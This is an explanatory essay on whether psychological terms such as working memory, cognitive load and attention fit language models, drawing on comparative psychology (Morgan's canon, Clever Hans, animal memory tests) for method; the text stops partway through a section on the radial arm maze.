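# When human cognitive terms apply to language models: working memory, overload and attention

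## What working memory, overload and attention mean in people and in language models

Working memory is the ability to hold a small amount of information for a short time and to use or change it, as people do when they add up a bill in their heads. Psychologists cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from performance on tests. They call a capacity or state inferred this way a construct. In recent years, researchers have given versions of the same tests to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have used the same terms to describe the results. Papers now report that models have a working memory, that too many items overload them, or that they run short of attention.

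One such claim comes from tests in which a model has to keep track of changing facts. The text pairs keys (people's names, say) with values (the cities where they live) and changes the values repeatedly, and at the end the model has to give the latest ones. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a study of how models cope with many instructions at once, reports that with the length of the text fixed, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered almost perfectly when it had two keys to track and scored below 5% when it had 46. *Unable to Forget* (2025), which varied the number of keys and updates in this way, concludes that models have working memory limits that the length of their input does not explain.

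Researchers measure the fall in accuracy and offer limited working memory as an explanation. Whether that explanation is good depends on what "working memory" implies.

### Working memory in people

The British psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch gave "working memory" much of its present meaning in 1974. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) recall in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* that the work began with the question of what short-term memory is for. Neuropsychologists had described a patient whose short-term store was severely reduced but who showed no obvious general deficit in thinking. This counted against the earlier theory that the small store people use to repeat back a telephone number also serves as a workspace for thinking.

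Baddeley and Hitch imitated the patient's deficit in healthy adults by filling their short-term memory with irrelevant items while they reasoned, read prose or learned lists. Three items or fewer made virtually no difference, while six consistently impaired all three activities, according to Kane, Conway and colleagues in *Variation in Working Memory Capacity as Variation in Executive Attention and Control*. The impairment was still moderate with six items. If the short-term store were the whole workspace, filling it should have nearly stopped people from reasoning, so Baddeley and Hitch proposed a system that both stores and processes information. A speech-based store, the phonological loop, loses words quickly unless the person silently repeats them. A "central executive" of limited capacity directs attention and processes information. Baddeley and Hitch later added a store for visual and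 spatial information.

Their evidence came from interference between two tasks. A falling score on a memory test alone could not have shown that memory shares a resource with reasoning and reading. The central executive remained the weak part of the theory. Critics called it a label for a little man in the head, and Hitch and colleagues concede that the early version was wide open to that criticism.

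The best-known estimate of working memory's capacity is seven items, plus or minus two, which the American psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, treats that number as largely a rhetorical device and argues for a limit of about four chunks. A chunk is a group of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. The string "fbicbsibmirs" has twelve letters, but someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in it has only four things to remember. The accuracy of an estimate in chunks therefore depends on how well the experimenter knows how people grouped the material, and Cowan counts a test as a pure measure of capacity only if it stops them from forming larger groups.

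Psychologists still disagree about what limits working memory. Cowan lists seven rival positions. One holds that the limit is set by time rather than by the number of items, and another that there is no special short-term faculty because all memory follows the same rules of interference. Uittenhove and Vergauwe (2019), in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, test a related proposal, that people can keep active only as many items as they can mentally cycle through in a short, constant time. A researcher who says a language model has a human-like capacity limit is therefore assuming one of several disputed accounts of human memory.

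### The standard tests

Digit span is the simplest working memory test. The subject sees or hears a list such as 1 8 7 9 1 2 and repeats it in order, and the score is usually the longest list repeated without error. In backward digit span, the subject repeats the list in reverse, as 2 1 9 7 8 1, and so has to rearrange the digits as well as remember them. Fifty American adults averaged 6.88 digits forward in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026). Participants in *Depressive Emotionality Moderates the Influence of the BDNF Val66Met Polymorphism*, a genetic study that used both versions, averaged 5.82 forward and 4.32 backward. Procedures differ between laboratories, so a gap of one digit between two studies means little, but within a single study people typically score lower backward than forward.

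Operation span adds arithmetic to a memory test. The subject memorises letters, for instance L, Q and S, and before or after each letter judges whether a sum such as (2 × 5) − 9 = 2 is correct (it is not). At the end the subject picks out the letters in order from a grid. The sums keep people from repeating the letters to themselves. In the automated version that *Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem* describes, each person's time limit per sum is their own average time in practice plus two and a half standard deviations. Psychologists call such tests complex span, and designed them to follow Baddeley and Hitch's idea that working memory both stores and processes information.

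In the n-back task, the subject watches a stream of letters and says, for each one, whether it matches the letter n places earlier. *Does Extreme Language Control Training Improve Cognitive Control?*, which compared professional interpreters with other groups, gives short 2-back examples in which the question is whether the last letter matches the one two places earlier.

| Sequence | Correct answer | Why |
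| --- | --- | --- |
| t d m d | match | d also stands two places back |
| t h m d | no match | d has not appeared before |
| d h m d | no match (lure) | d stands three places back |
| t h d d | no match (lure) | d stands one place back |

A lure is an item that matches the current one but appeared at a nearby, wrong distance. People respond to lures more slowly and less accurately, evidently because they remember that the letter occurred but are unsure where. After every letter, they must also drop the oldest item, add the new one and shift the rest along. Cowan excludes n-back from his estimates of pure capacity in people because this updating may itself take up storage. N-back is nevertheless the test researchers have most often used to claim that language models have a human-like capacity limit.

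### Cognitive load and selective attention

Talk of overload comes from a theory about teaching that the educational psychologist John Sweller introduced in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988). He wanted to explain why solving conventional problems teaches novices so little. Novices tend to compare their current state with the goal and search for a step that narrows the gap. Sweller suggested that this search uses up processing capacity they need for learning the patterns that experts rely on.

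Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory. Cognitive load theory divides it by source. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself. It grows with the number of elements a person must handle together, as *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* explains. A student can learn the symbols for iron and oxygen one at a time, but must keep every term in mind at once to balance a chemical equation. Extraneous load comes from the way the material is presented. Printing a diagram's labels on the other side of the page makes the same lesson harder because the reader has to remember each label while turning the page. The two loads add together. Some authors have counted a further, "germane" load, the resources a learner devotes to handling intrinsic load, but *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* quotes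 a critic who finds it "essentially indistinguishable from intrinsic load".

Overload means that performance falls because the total demand exceeds a limited capacity. For overload to explain the drop in performance, demand and capacity must be measured independently of that drop. Otherwise, "overload" is only another name for it. Measuring them is harder in cognitive load theory because the load depends on the learner's expertise. For example, a chemist may treat as one element what a beginner treats as six.

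Selective attention means giving priority to some information over competing information. The standard example is a guest at a cocktail party who follows one voice and ignores the others. Kane and colleagues use the example of an American driving in Dublin, who has to keep the rule "keep left" in mind against years of habit. They see this as the core of working memory, and they define working memory capacity as the ability to keep relevant information accessible, or to retrieve it, despite interference, distraction or conflict. Shipstead, Lindsey and colleagues (2014) describe this school of thought as equating the capacity with using attention to select what matters and resist what does not. On this view, a person with poor working memory is easily distracted, rather than short of room as Cowan holds.

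### How a transformer reads and writes

Most of today's language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The network is a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. Each position in the text therefore has its own running vector, which Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, calls the model's working representation of that position. After the last layer, the vector at the final position is used to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

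The context window is the text a model can read at once when it produces its next token. By late 2025 the largest windows held millions of tokens, according to *AI Meets Brain*, a survey of memory in brains and machines (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

Part of each layer processes each position separately, and another part, the attention mechanism, moves information between positions. At the current position, it gives a score to each position up to that point, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of what those positions contain. The weights are calculated with softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. Scores of 3, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Each layer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own scores and passes on its own average.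 One head may put nearly all its weight on the previous word while another spreads its weight over the whole page.

During a single pass through its layers, a language model has to hold intermediate results in the vectors it updates at each layer. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) gives the example of completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine was". The model must first identify John Lennon, whom the text never mentions, and then use that result to identify Yoko Ono. Earlier work cited in the paper found that the early layers resolve the first step, but the later layers often fail to complete the second.

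When a model writes out its steps before it answers, each step becomes part of the context, and the model can read it back. This can make its answers much more accurate. *WMIP* (2026), a study of how models track changing quantities, cites results for three models from 2022 on a puzzle in which objects are swapped repeatedly. The models scored near chance when they answered directly and between 53% and 85% when they reasoned in writing. The model also reads back any mistakes it writes.

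### Two meanings of "attention"

In psychology, attention is limited, and people direct it according to their goals. A driver who follows the radio has less attention for the road. A language model's attention mechanism runs in every head of every layer for every token, whatever the task. Its weights sum to one whether the answer is right or wrong, and processing a long text does not deplete it.

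Because attention weights must sum to one, positions compete for them, which gives the phrase "limited attention" some plausibility. Suppose the relevant position scores 3 points above every other. It receives about 67% of the weight when there are ten irrelevant positions, but only about 2% when there are a thousand. The result also depends on the gap between the scores, which training determines. With a gap of 10 points, the relevant position still gets about 96% of the weight among a thousand others. The formula alone therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on how many items a model can attend to.

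A model can also show selective attention in the psychologist's sense, if it answers from the relevant passage and distracting passages don't change its answer. Attention heads may produce this behaviour, but so may later parts of the network that process their output, so a chart of attention weights doesn't directly measure selective attention.

Hu and Lewis compare the attention mechanism in language models to memory retrieval in people. Some theories of how people understand sentences hold that a word acts as a cue and retrieves matching material from memory, as a verb might retrieve its subject from several words before. The attention mechanism also retrieves by matching, so on this comparison it looks more like recall than concentration.

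### Why earlier items stay available to a model

In the 2-back test, a person sees each letter briefly and then has to remember it. A model that takes the test as text still has every earlier letter in its context when it answers, and its attention heads can draw on any of them directly.

Wang and colleagues gave ten memory tasks to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Every model perfectly reproduced lists of up to twenty digits, three times as many as the average person can recall. Telling the models to act like human participants did not change their performance on that task, and reminding them that people have limited memory made only a few of them perform more like people.

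A language model always takes a working memory test with the list still in its context, and a model that reasons in writing also takes notes. Researchers would discard human data collected under these conditions. Cowan excludes tests in which the material stays visible during recall, since people can look again and refresh their memory. Waris, Soveri and colleagues (2017), in *A Latent Factor Analysis of Working Memory Measures Using Large-Scale Data*, ran ten working memory tests online and dropped 38 of 711 participants because they admitted to using aids such as note-taking. *WMIP* mentions a similar objection to a spatial memory test for models, that the prompt contains the full history of moves, so the model arguably doesn't need to maintain it.

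Still, some models do badly even with the list in their input. Gong tested 15 modest-sized models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), on n-back without letting them reason in writing. Gong measured performance with d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as a subject gets better at telling matches from non-matches. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. Gong reasons that because the letters stay in the input, the limit must arise when the model retrieves an item and uses it to decide. A person who reads the wrong row of a printed timetable makes a comparable error, which we wouldn't call forgetting.

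The one thing a transformer still has to hold outside the text is unwritten intermediate results, such as the name John Lennon in the example above, which exist only in the running vectors. A test that puts all the relevant items in the prompt and asks for one of them back may not require the model to hold much in this way.

### Three strengths of claim

"The model has a limited working memory" can assert three different things, and they need different evidence.

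**The claim that a model scores like a person** can be tested by comparing their scores. The answer varies with the test and the model. The scores of Gong's models fall on n-back as n increases, as people's do, while the models that Wang and colleagues tested were close to perfect on all ten tasks, including n-back up to three places. A model can also be made to score more like a person. Wang and colleagues built a program that lets a model store no more than four short summaries and answer only from those. The model's scores came much closer to human scores, but its pattern of forgetting did not always become more human.

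**The model has a capacity that plays the same role.** Hu and Lewis say that almost any task produces partial results, and that working memory's role is to keep them available for later steps. They think the concept extends to transformers, but they warn against assuming that the human limit does too. Liang and colleagues identify a model's working memory with its context window. This accounts for storage well enough, but much of the processing that Baddeley and Hitch had in mind happens in the model's layers. It also gives a capacity of millions of tokens, whereas the first n-back study of ChatGPT put the model's working memory limit at about three, so the two figures can't describe the same capacity. Anyone who claims that a model has a capacity with this role has to specify which part of the system they mean. They then have to show that loading this part harms the different activities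 it is supposed to serve, as Baddeley and Hitch did with their six irrelevant items.

**The model works by the same mechanism.** This means that the same kind of process produces the limit in people and in the model. Gong notes that similar errors can arise from different mechanisms, so behaviour alone will not settle whether the mechanism is shared. Hitch and colleagues say that the dispute over whether short-term memories decay with time is likely to stay open until better methods exist. Anyone claiming a shared mechanism therefore has to specify which theory of human memory they mean. Silent rehearsal against decay is a poor candidate for a model whose items all remain in its context. Interference between similar items is a better one, because it can disrupt retrieval even when nothing has been lost.

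None of these claims implies another. A model that repeats twenty digits does not score like a person, but it may have something that serves the function of working memory with a much larger capacity. Two systems could also share a mechanism and differ tenfold in capacity.

*Unable to Forget* looks beyond scores and tests whether what strains human working memory also strains a model's capacity, as it should if the two are analogous. It uses the word-length effect, which is that people recall lists of long words less well than lists of short ones. The experiment kept the number of keys and updates constant and made the values longer. In some models, accuracy held steady at first, while the values were short. This is the right kind of test for a claim about role, but the word-length effect is an unreliable standard. Hitch and colleagues report that later studies questioned whether the time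 a word takes to say affects recall at all. Longer values also give a model more tokens to reproduce correctly, which could lower its accuracy even if no store had filled up.

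## When animal researchers prefer the simpler explanation

When a test score could reflect either a mental capacity or something simpler, researchers must choose between two explanations. Psychologists who study animals have argued about how to choose for more than a century. Much of the argument concerns a rule that the British scientist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894 in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*. He wrote that nobody may explain an action by "a higher psychical faculty" if a faculty "which stands lower in the psychological scale" can explain it. Other psychologists soon named the rule Morgan's canon.

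Morgan's best-known example is his own dog, which learned to open a latched gate after lifting the latch with its head by accident. This "happy escape", as Halina (2026) recounts in *Morgan's Canon*, eventually led to a learned way of opening the gate. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might think that the dog understood latches. In *Against Morgan's Canon*, the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick contrasts reason, here an abstract grasp of how the latch works, with trial and error, in which the dog only connects an action with a result it wants. Trial and error is lower on Morgan's scale and explains everything the dog did, so the canon rules out crediting the dog with reason.

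Morgan's canon allows that animals may sometimes reason. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* quotes his 1903 restatement, where he added that the canon "by no means excludes" a higher process when there is independent evidence that the animal has it. In the gate example, the useful evidence is how the dog learned. If the dog had opened an unfamiliar kind of latch on its first attempt, trial and error would have been a much weaker explanation.

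### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin named Hans appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, or a visitor would ask a question, and Hans would tap out the answer with a hoof. Believers and sceptics argued until a scientific commission assigned the psychologist Oskar Pfungst to test him. According to Skeptical Inquirer (2013), most of Pfungst's experiments compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not.

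Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes Pfungst's account of a test of addition. Von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear, and then Pfungst whispered another. Each man knew only his own number, so only Hans could have known the sum. Hans gave the right answer in 3 of 31 tests. Pfungst repeated each test immediately, this time with the experimenters knowing the sum, and Hans did far better.

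The sums were equally hard in both conditions, so a horse that could add should have done equally well in both. Hans had been watching the questioner. People who knew the answer moved very slightly, without realising it, when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw this.

Pfungst did not need Morgan's canon to reach this conclusion, because the two explanations predicted different outcomes when nobody knew the answer, and the results fitted only one of them. The true explanation was also not obviously simple. Hans noticed movements so small that the people making them were unaware of them, which is an impressive skill, even if it ranks below arithmetic on Morgan's scale.

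### When both explanations fit

The canon matters most when no experiment has yet distinguished between the rival explanations. In *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, Voudouris describes such a case in birds that store food. In a 1999 experiment, scrub jays hid peanuts and kibble in different places. The experimenters later fed them one food until they had had enough of it, then let them search. The jays looked mainly where they had hidden the other food, even when the experimenters had secretly removed it. They evidently remembered what they had put where. Some researchers have gone further and argued that such birds can relive past events.

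In 2023 Johanni Brea and colleagues built two computer models of a food-storing bird. In both, the bird remembers which food is where, but the models differ in how it decides where to store more. In the first model, the bird keeps a list of past episodes, recording for each one the place, how hungry it was and whether it found its food. It compares the present situation with that list before it stores anything. In the second model, the bird's preference for a place goes up when it finds its food there and down when the food has gone or spoiled, and it keeps no list of episodes. Both models accounted for the results of 28 experiments.

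Fitzpatrick finds several versions of the canon in the literature, and what a researcher should conclude about the birds depends on the version. Under what he calls the conservative canon, researchers should conclude, at least provisionally, that the birds do not relive anything. Under the restraining canon, they should not accept the richer explanation, but they need not accept the simpler one either. Morgan himself used the canon in both ways. Fitzpatrick also describes a prohibitive canon, which bans mental explanations of animal behaviour altogether and was popular with early twentieth-century behaviourists. A fourth version, the cautionary canon, is only a warning to students to remember Clever Hans.

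The difference between the conservative and restraining versions has affected disputes, including one about metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own mental states. In a common test, an animal can either make a risky choice about increasingly ambiguous stimuli or decline to answer. If it declines mostly on the ambiguous ones, it may be aware of its own uncertainty, or it may have learned that answering those items is rarely rewarded. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that processes without self-monitoring could explain the existing results, and concluded that we should for now refuse to credit animals with metacognition. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism" because Carruthers treats the mere possibility of a lower explanation as a reason to believe it.

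### What "simpler" means

Researchers who invoke the canon often take "lower" to mean "simpler" and cite Ockham's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable when other things are equal. Morgan warned against this, writing that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He thought that the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour was often the one we would give for a human's. *Revisiting Morgan's Canon* gives the example of a dog that avoids its owner's eye after chewing a shoe. The simplest explanation is that the dog knows it has done wrong, which is the kind of explanation Morgan wanted to block.

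On this reading, Morgan's canon guards against anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting animals with human traits. Halina reports an objection from the psychologist Roger Thomas that Morgan could hardly have wanted to remove the human viewpoint altogether, because he believed researchers had to examine their own minds first and then reason by analogy to the animal's.

Most researchers today nevertheless read the canon as a rule about simplicity, but they disagree about what makes an explanation simple. Some count the mental processes in the animal and prefer the explanation with the fewest. Others count the evolutionary changes each explanation requires. A third group ranks the processes and considers associative learning before reasoning as an explanation. In associative learning, an animal connects two things because they have occurred together. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound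 of a bell that had regularly come before food. A cat in a puzzle box learns in a related way. It tries many movements until one happens to open the box, and over repeated attempts it makes that movement more often.

Counting processes and counting evolutionary changes can support opposite conclusions about the same animal. Suppose that chimpanzees and people solve a problem in a similar way, and that people solve it by reasoning about causes. If we count processes, it is simpler to assume that chimpanzees use only associative learning than that they use both associative learning and causal reasoning. But people and chimpanzees shared an ancestor six to eight million years ago, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*. If that ancestor reasoned about causes and both species inherited the ability, it had to evolve only once. If the two species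 behave alike because of different mechanisms that evolved separately, two mechanisms had to evolve. If we count evolutionary changes, then, it is simpler to assume that chimpanzees reason about causes. Fitzpatrick credits this type of argument to the philosopher Elliott Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal.

The evolutionary count also has a weakness. It comes to two changes only if the chimpanzee's mechanism evolved after the species separated. Associative learning is far older than either species, so if it can produce the chimpanzee's behaviour, only the human ability is new and both hypotheses need one change. A researcher therefore has to know whether associative learning could produce the behaviour before doing the count, and that was a large part of the dispute.

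Voudouris lists nine definitions of simplicity that comparative psychologists have used, including the process that takes the least energy and the one that needs the least experience. The definition based on experience can also reverse the usual ranking. Some psychologists have called the richer explanation simpler because an animal that understands what others want might act correctly in a new situation, whereas an animal that relies on association would need a long history of suitable rewards.

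Sometimes both sides of a dispute claim simplicity. In 2020 Annette Fayet and colleagues reported that two Atlantic puffins, one in Wales and one in Iceland, seemed to scratch themselves with sticks, which the team interpreted as tool use. Benjamin Farrar, a comparative psychologist, thought it simpler that a puffin playing with a stick had scratched itself by accident, since herons and cormorants also play with objects. Others thought tool use was simpler, because puffins already build nests, which takes fine motor control and some understanding of materials. There were only two sightings, one of them unrecorded, so both sides relied on simplicity in place of evidence that nobody had.

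### The case against a general rule

Fitzpatrick argues that comparative psychology does not need the canon in any of its versions. Its defenders usually say that people are too quick to see human abilities in animals. He agrees that this is a danger, but says researchers can avoid it by staying neutral until the evidence favours one explanation. Preferring the lower explanation by default makes researchers more likely to miss abilities that animals do have.

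Researchers who look for a simple explanation only when an animal succeeds will underestimate animals, because failures can have simple explanations too. In a common test of whether animals keep track of hidden objects, the experimenter puts a reward in an opaque container and then moves the reward to a new hiding place. Dogs failed, and researchers concluded that they lacked the ability. Several years later, as Voudouris recounts, others proposed that the dogs had been attending to the container because it was more noticeable than the hiding place.

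The psychologist Sara Shettleworth defends the default by arguing that simple forms of learning are widespread among animals and sophisticated ones are probably rare, so the simple explanation is more likely before anyone has seen the data. Fitzpatrick replies that associative learning may explain less than its defenders assume. Charles Gallistel and others have argued that richer theories of information processing explain even standard conditioning experiments better. Voudouris reports a related charge of circularity from the philosopher Irina Meketa, who argues that associative learning looks widespread partly because researchers have treated it as the most likely explanation wherever it fits.

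The argument from rarity is also weaker for chimpanzees, because they are closely related to humans, who have the abilities in question. Fitzpatrick accepts that background knowledge can favour a lower explanation. Fruit flies, for instance, probably have brains too small for metacognition. But in that case our knowledge of fruit flies justifies the lower explanation, and a general preference for lower processes adds nothing.

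Some researchers call the associative explanation the "null hypothesis", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it differs from a statistical null hypothesis. Under a statistical null hypothesis, a difference in the data is due to extraneous variables, and researchers can calculate whether the data are too unusual for that. Associative learning is a substantive theory of how the animal works. No such test justifies making it the default, so its supporters have to argue for it as they would for any other theory.

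Fitzpatrick proposes replacing the canon with what he calls evidentialism, the view that researchers should accept an explanation only when the evidence favours it over its rivals, whether those are higher or lower. For the food-storing birds, this means leaving the question open and looking for an experiment in which the two models predict different behaviour.

In 2013, the philosopher Cameron Buckner criticized "anthropofabulation," his word for measuring animals against an inflated picture of human performance. People tend to imagine that they solve everyday problems by conscious reasoning, and then fault an animal for relying on cues and habits. But many people who open a latched gate like Morgan's every day learned to do it by fiddling with the latch, and could not explain how it works. If intelligent gate-opening requires understanding the mechanism, some of them fail the test too.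 A fair comparison needs data on what people actually do in the same test, with the same chance to use cues.

Buckner's point doesn't show that the dog is cleverer than we thought, because the dog and its owner may both use trial and error. In that case, the mistake was to assume a difference between them.

### A narrower rule

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes defends associative explanations but does not give them automatic priority. In *Simple minds*, she uses chimpanzee cooperation to argue that researchers make two opposite mistakes: "association-blindness", the failure to consider associative learning as a possible cause of complex behaviour, and "simple-mindedness", the assumption that an associative explanation is better than a more cognitive one.

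Halina draws a limited rule from this approach. If researchers know that a species is capable of a simple process, they should rule out that process before they infer a more sophisticated one. Associative learning often qualifies, since nearly all vertebrates show it, as do honeybees and cuttlefish among the invertebrates. Researchers should test for it first because they already know the species is capable of it, so the rule requires no general theory of simplicity. Morgan's 1903 addition applies the same reasoning to higher processes, which researchers can use to explain behavior once they have independent evidence that the animal has them.

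Most of Fitzpatrick's objections do not defeat this rule, because researchers use it to choose what to test and then judge the explanations by the results. Meketa's charge of circularity still applies to some extent. If the evidence that a species learns by association comes from experiments that other theories explain equally well, it is not independent.

The animal must also have had the opportunity to use the simple process. A dog can learn to open a gate by trial and error only if it has had time to try, and Hans could read his questioner only while the questioner knew the answer. A researcher who proposes a simple cause should therefore be able to say which experience or cue was available, so that another researcher can remove it, as Pfungst did. The suggestion that "some kind of association" might explain the behaviour is too vague to test this way.

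### How working researchers use the canon

Much of this debate relies on philosophers' claims about what comparative psychologists believe. In *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (2025), Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues surveyed 220 comparative psychologists about the canon and the division of explanations into associative and cognitive ones. Around half said that one or both of these ideas were useful for designing control experiments. The figure combines the two ideas, so it does not show how many find the canon itself useful.

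Halina, who co-wrote the survey, reports that its results partly contradict the published literature. In particular, scientists do not seem to think of the canon as a rule about associative versus cognitive processes, although critics often attack it as one. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial in the journal that published the survey, concludes that researchers still value the canon but apply it more flexibly than they used to.

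Support for Morgan's canon looked stronger in an earlier survey of 210 researchers, *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, where over 70% agreed somewhat or strongly that the canon is important for interpreting experiments. But many of those who added comments called it ambiguous or warned against applying it blindly, and most who defended it had in mind a particular principle that they associated with it, such as parsimony. The result therefore doesn't show that a majority supports any one rule, and a researcher who cites the canon in a paper still has to say which process they consider simpler and why.

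Both surveys record what researchers say they do, which may differ from how they treat a rival's data. Still, most critics of the canon could accept using it to design controls. Voudouris argues that simplicity should help researchers think of hypotheses but should play no part in choosing between them. Asking what a less sophisticated animal would need to pass the same test may lead a psychologist to a rival explanation, even if "less sophisticated" has no exact definition. Good rival explanations can take a long time to find. Psychologists had been studying memory for past events in crows, jays and their relatives for at least two decades before Brea and colleagues published their associative model.

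## How animal researchers establish a capacity, with working memory as the example

To make a positive case that an animal has a capacity, researchers need a situation in which an animal with the capacity would behave differently from one without it. Ruling out one simple explanation of the animal's success is not enough, because another may fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1990 paper in which Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson ask "what the animal would have done if its circumstances had been different" in specified ways. Watching wild animals rarely answers this question, because researchers don't control the animals' circumstances.

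### Training in one situation and testing in another

Heyes proposed a method she calls triangulation. Researchers train an animal until it reliably solves a problem, then give it a new problem for which the rival explanations of its success predict different choices.

In 1998 Heyes illustrated the method with a proposed experiment on whether chimpanzees understand that others see things. In earlier work, chimpanzees had learned to follow advice about hidden food from a person who had watched someone hide it, and to ignore a person who had not. They may have understood that the first person knew where the food was, or learned to pick whoever had stayed in the room. Heyes suggested letting trained chimpanzees try on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, with rims of different colours. Two advisers would then stay in the room while someone hid the food, each wearing one of the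 pairs. The chimpanzees could not choose between them by picking whoever had stayed, but a chimpanzee that understands seeing should follow the adviser in the transparent pair.

The training shows that the animal can handle the procedure and wants the reward, so a failure on the new problem is less likely to be due to confusion or lack of motivation. Researchers have to judge performance on the new problem by the first few trials, or withhold rewards during it. Otherwise the animal can learn a new rule during the test.

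Fumihiro Kano and colleagues ran a related experiment with great apes in 2019. Some apes learned from their own experience that a barrier was opaque, and others that a similar-looking barrier was see-through from close up. All the apes then watched a film in which one person moved an object while another stood behind such a barrier. The apes that had learned that the barrier was opaque tended to look where the person behind it would wrongly expect to find the object. Since both groups saw the same film, a learned rule about what was visible on screen cannot explain the difference between them.

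### Errors and limits as evidence

Alex Taylor, Amalia Bastos and colleagues argued in 2022 that animal researchers pay too much attention to whether animals succeed, because many different processes can produce success. They recommend signature testing, which uses the whole pattern of performance, including errors, limits and biases, to narrow down the possible mechanisms. For example, a schoolchild and a calculator may both answer 7 × 8 correctly. When the child is wrong, the answer is often 48 or 63, which are neighbours of 56 in the multiplication table, but there is no reason to expect a faulty calculator to produce those errors.

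Some signatures are better evidence of working memory than others. Forgetting over time is weak evidence, since almost anything that stores information can lose it. Errors that depend on what the animal was remembering a minute earlier are stronger evidence, because fewer mechanisms would produce them. The researcher still has to check that rival mechanisms would not produce the same errors, so signature testing, like triangulation, requires specifying those mechanisms.

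### How a flawed test hid an ability in dogs

Researchers once concluded that dogs lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of an object after it goes out of sight. Others later suspected that the dogs had failed the test only because they were paying attention to the container that carried the reward.

Corsin Müller and colleagues tested this explanation in 2014. Moving the object in a container made dogs do worse even on visible displacements, in which the dog can see the object go to its hiding place. An inability to track hidden objects would not explain that. Other researchers then used different tests. Dogs could still find a treat in one of two boxes at the ends of a beam after researchers turned the beam 90 degrees. Dogs also looked longer when a bone seemed to have changed size or colour behind a screen. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition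 To Computers*, report that several independent measures now suggest that dogs have object permanence. A flaw in any one of them is unlikely to affect the others.

A researcher who is sure that an animal has an ability can always blame the test when the animal fails. The case for dogs is convincing because Müller's team checked whether the test was to blame.

Tests can also depend on the wrong sense. Dogs fail the mirror test, in which an animal has to notice a mark on its own forehead in a mirror. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) describes a version based on smell, which dogs pass by spending less time sniffing their own urine than that of other dogs.

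### Matching after a delay

The standard test of short-term memory in animals is delayed matching to sample. In the version that *What did you choose just now* describes, a chimpanzee touches a picture on a screen, waits, and then chooses between that picture and another. Researchers lengthen the wait and measure how fast accuracy falls. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) cites an analysis of more than 90 data sets from 25 species, from bees to primates. Almost all species scored near the maximum when there was no delay, so testing without a delay reveals little about how their memories differ.

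An animal may pass this test without keeping the sample in mind if every trial uses new pictures, because it can choose the one that looks familiar. When the same few pictures come up all day, they all look familiar, so the animal has to remember which one it saw last.

In 2013, Benjamin Basile and Robert Hampton tested rhesus monkeys' memory for familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A second task during the delay reduced the monkeys' accuracy with familiar pictures, and harder tasks reduced it more, but accuracy with unfamiliar pictures did not change. This is among the best evidence that monkeys and people share a capacity, because, as in Baddeley and Hitch's experiments, the second task interferes only when something has to be held actively in memory. According to later work that Read and colleagues cite, monkeys can also hold unfamiliar pictures this way, so the 2013 result shows only that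 they did not need to in that experiment.

### Interference from other memories

Pigeons make a characteristic error in delayed matching. If red was correct on the last trial and green is correct now, the pigeon is more likely to peck red than if green had been correct both times. Douglas Grant reported this effect in 1975. Longer gaps between trials reduce it. Psychologists call it proactive interference, and people also show it when they learn one list after another.

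The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because a pigeon that tends to repeat its last rewarded choice would make the same errors even if no memories were competing.

Martin-Ordas, Atencia and Fernandez-Navarro (2020), in *Forgetting in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, studied interference by having chimpanzees remember where a reward was and then giving them a second task with a reward in a different place. The second task made them worse at finding the first reward. It made no significant difference whether the second task came soon after the first or just before the chimpanzees searched. If the second task had interrupted a memory that was still forming, it should have done more harm when it came early, so competition between the two memories fits the result better.

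Great apes can partly overcome competition between memories. In *Great apes selectively retrieve relevant memories to guide action*, Bobrowicz, Johansson and Osvath (2020) gave chimpanzees and an orangutan tool-use tasks that called up conflicting memories. The conflict hampered the apes, but they managed to act on the more relevant memory. This is close to what Kane and colleagues mean by working memory capacity in people, which is the ability to reach relevant information despite interference. The result does not show that apes have a store of limited size.

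### The radial arm maze

In 1976 David Olton and Robert Samuelson put rats in the centre of a maze with eight arms and a piece of food at the end of each. They did not replace the food, so a rat that returned to an arm gained nothing. The rats typically visited more than seven different arms in their first eight choices, compared with an average of about 5.3 if they had chosen at random.

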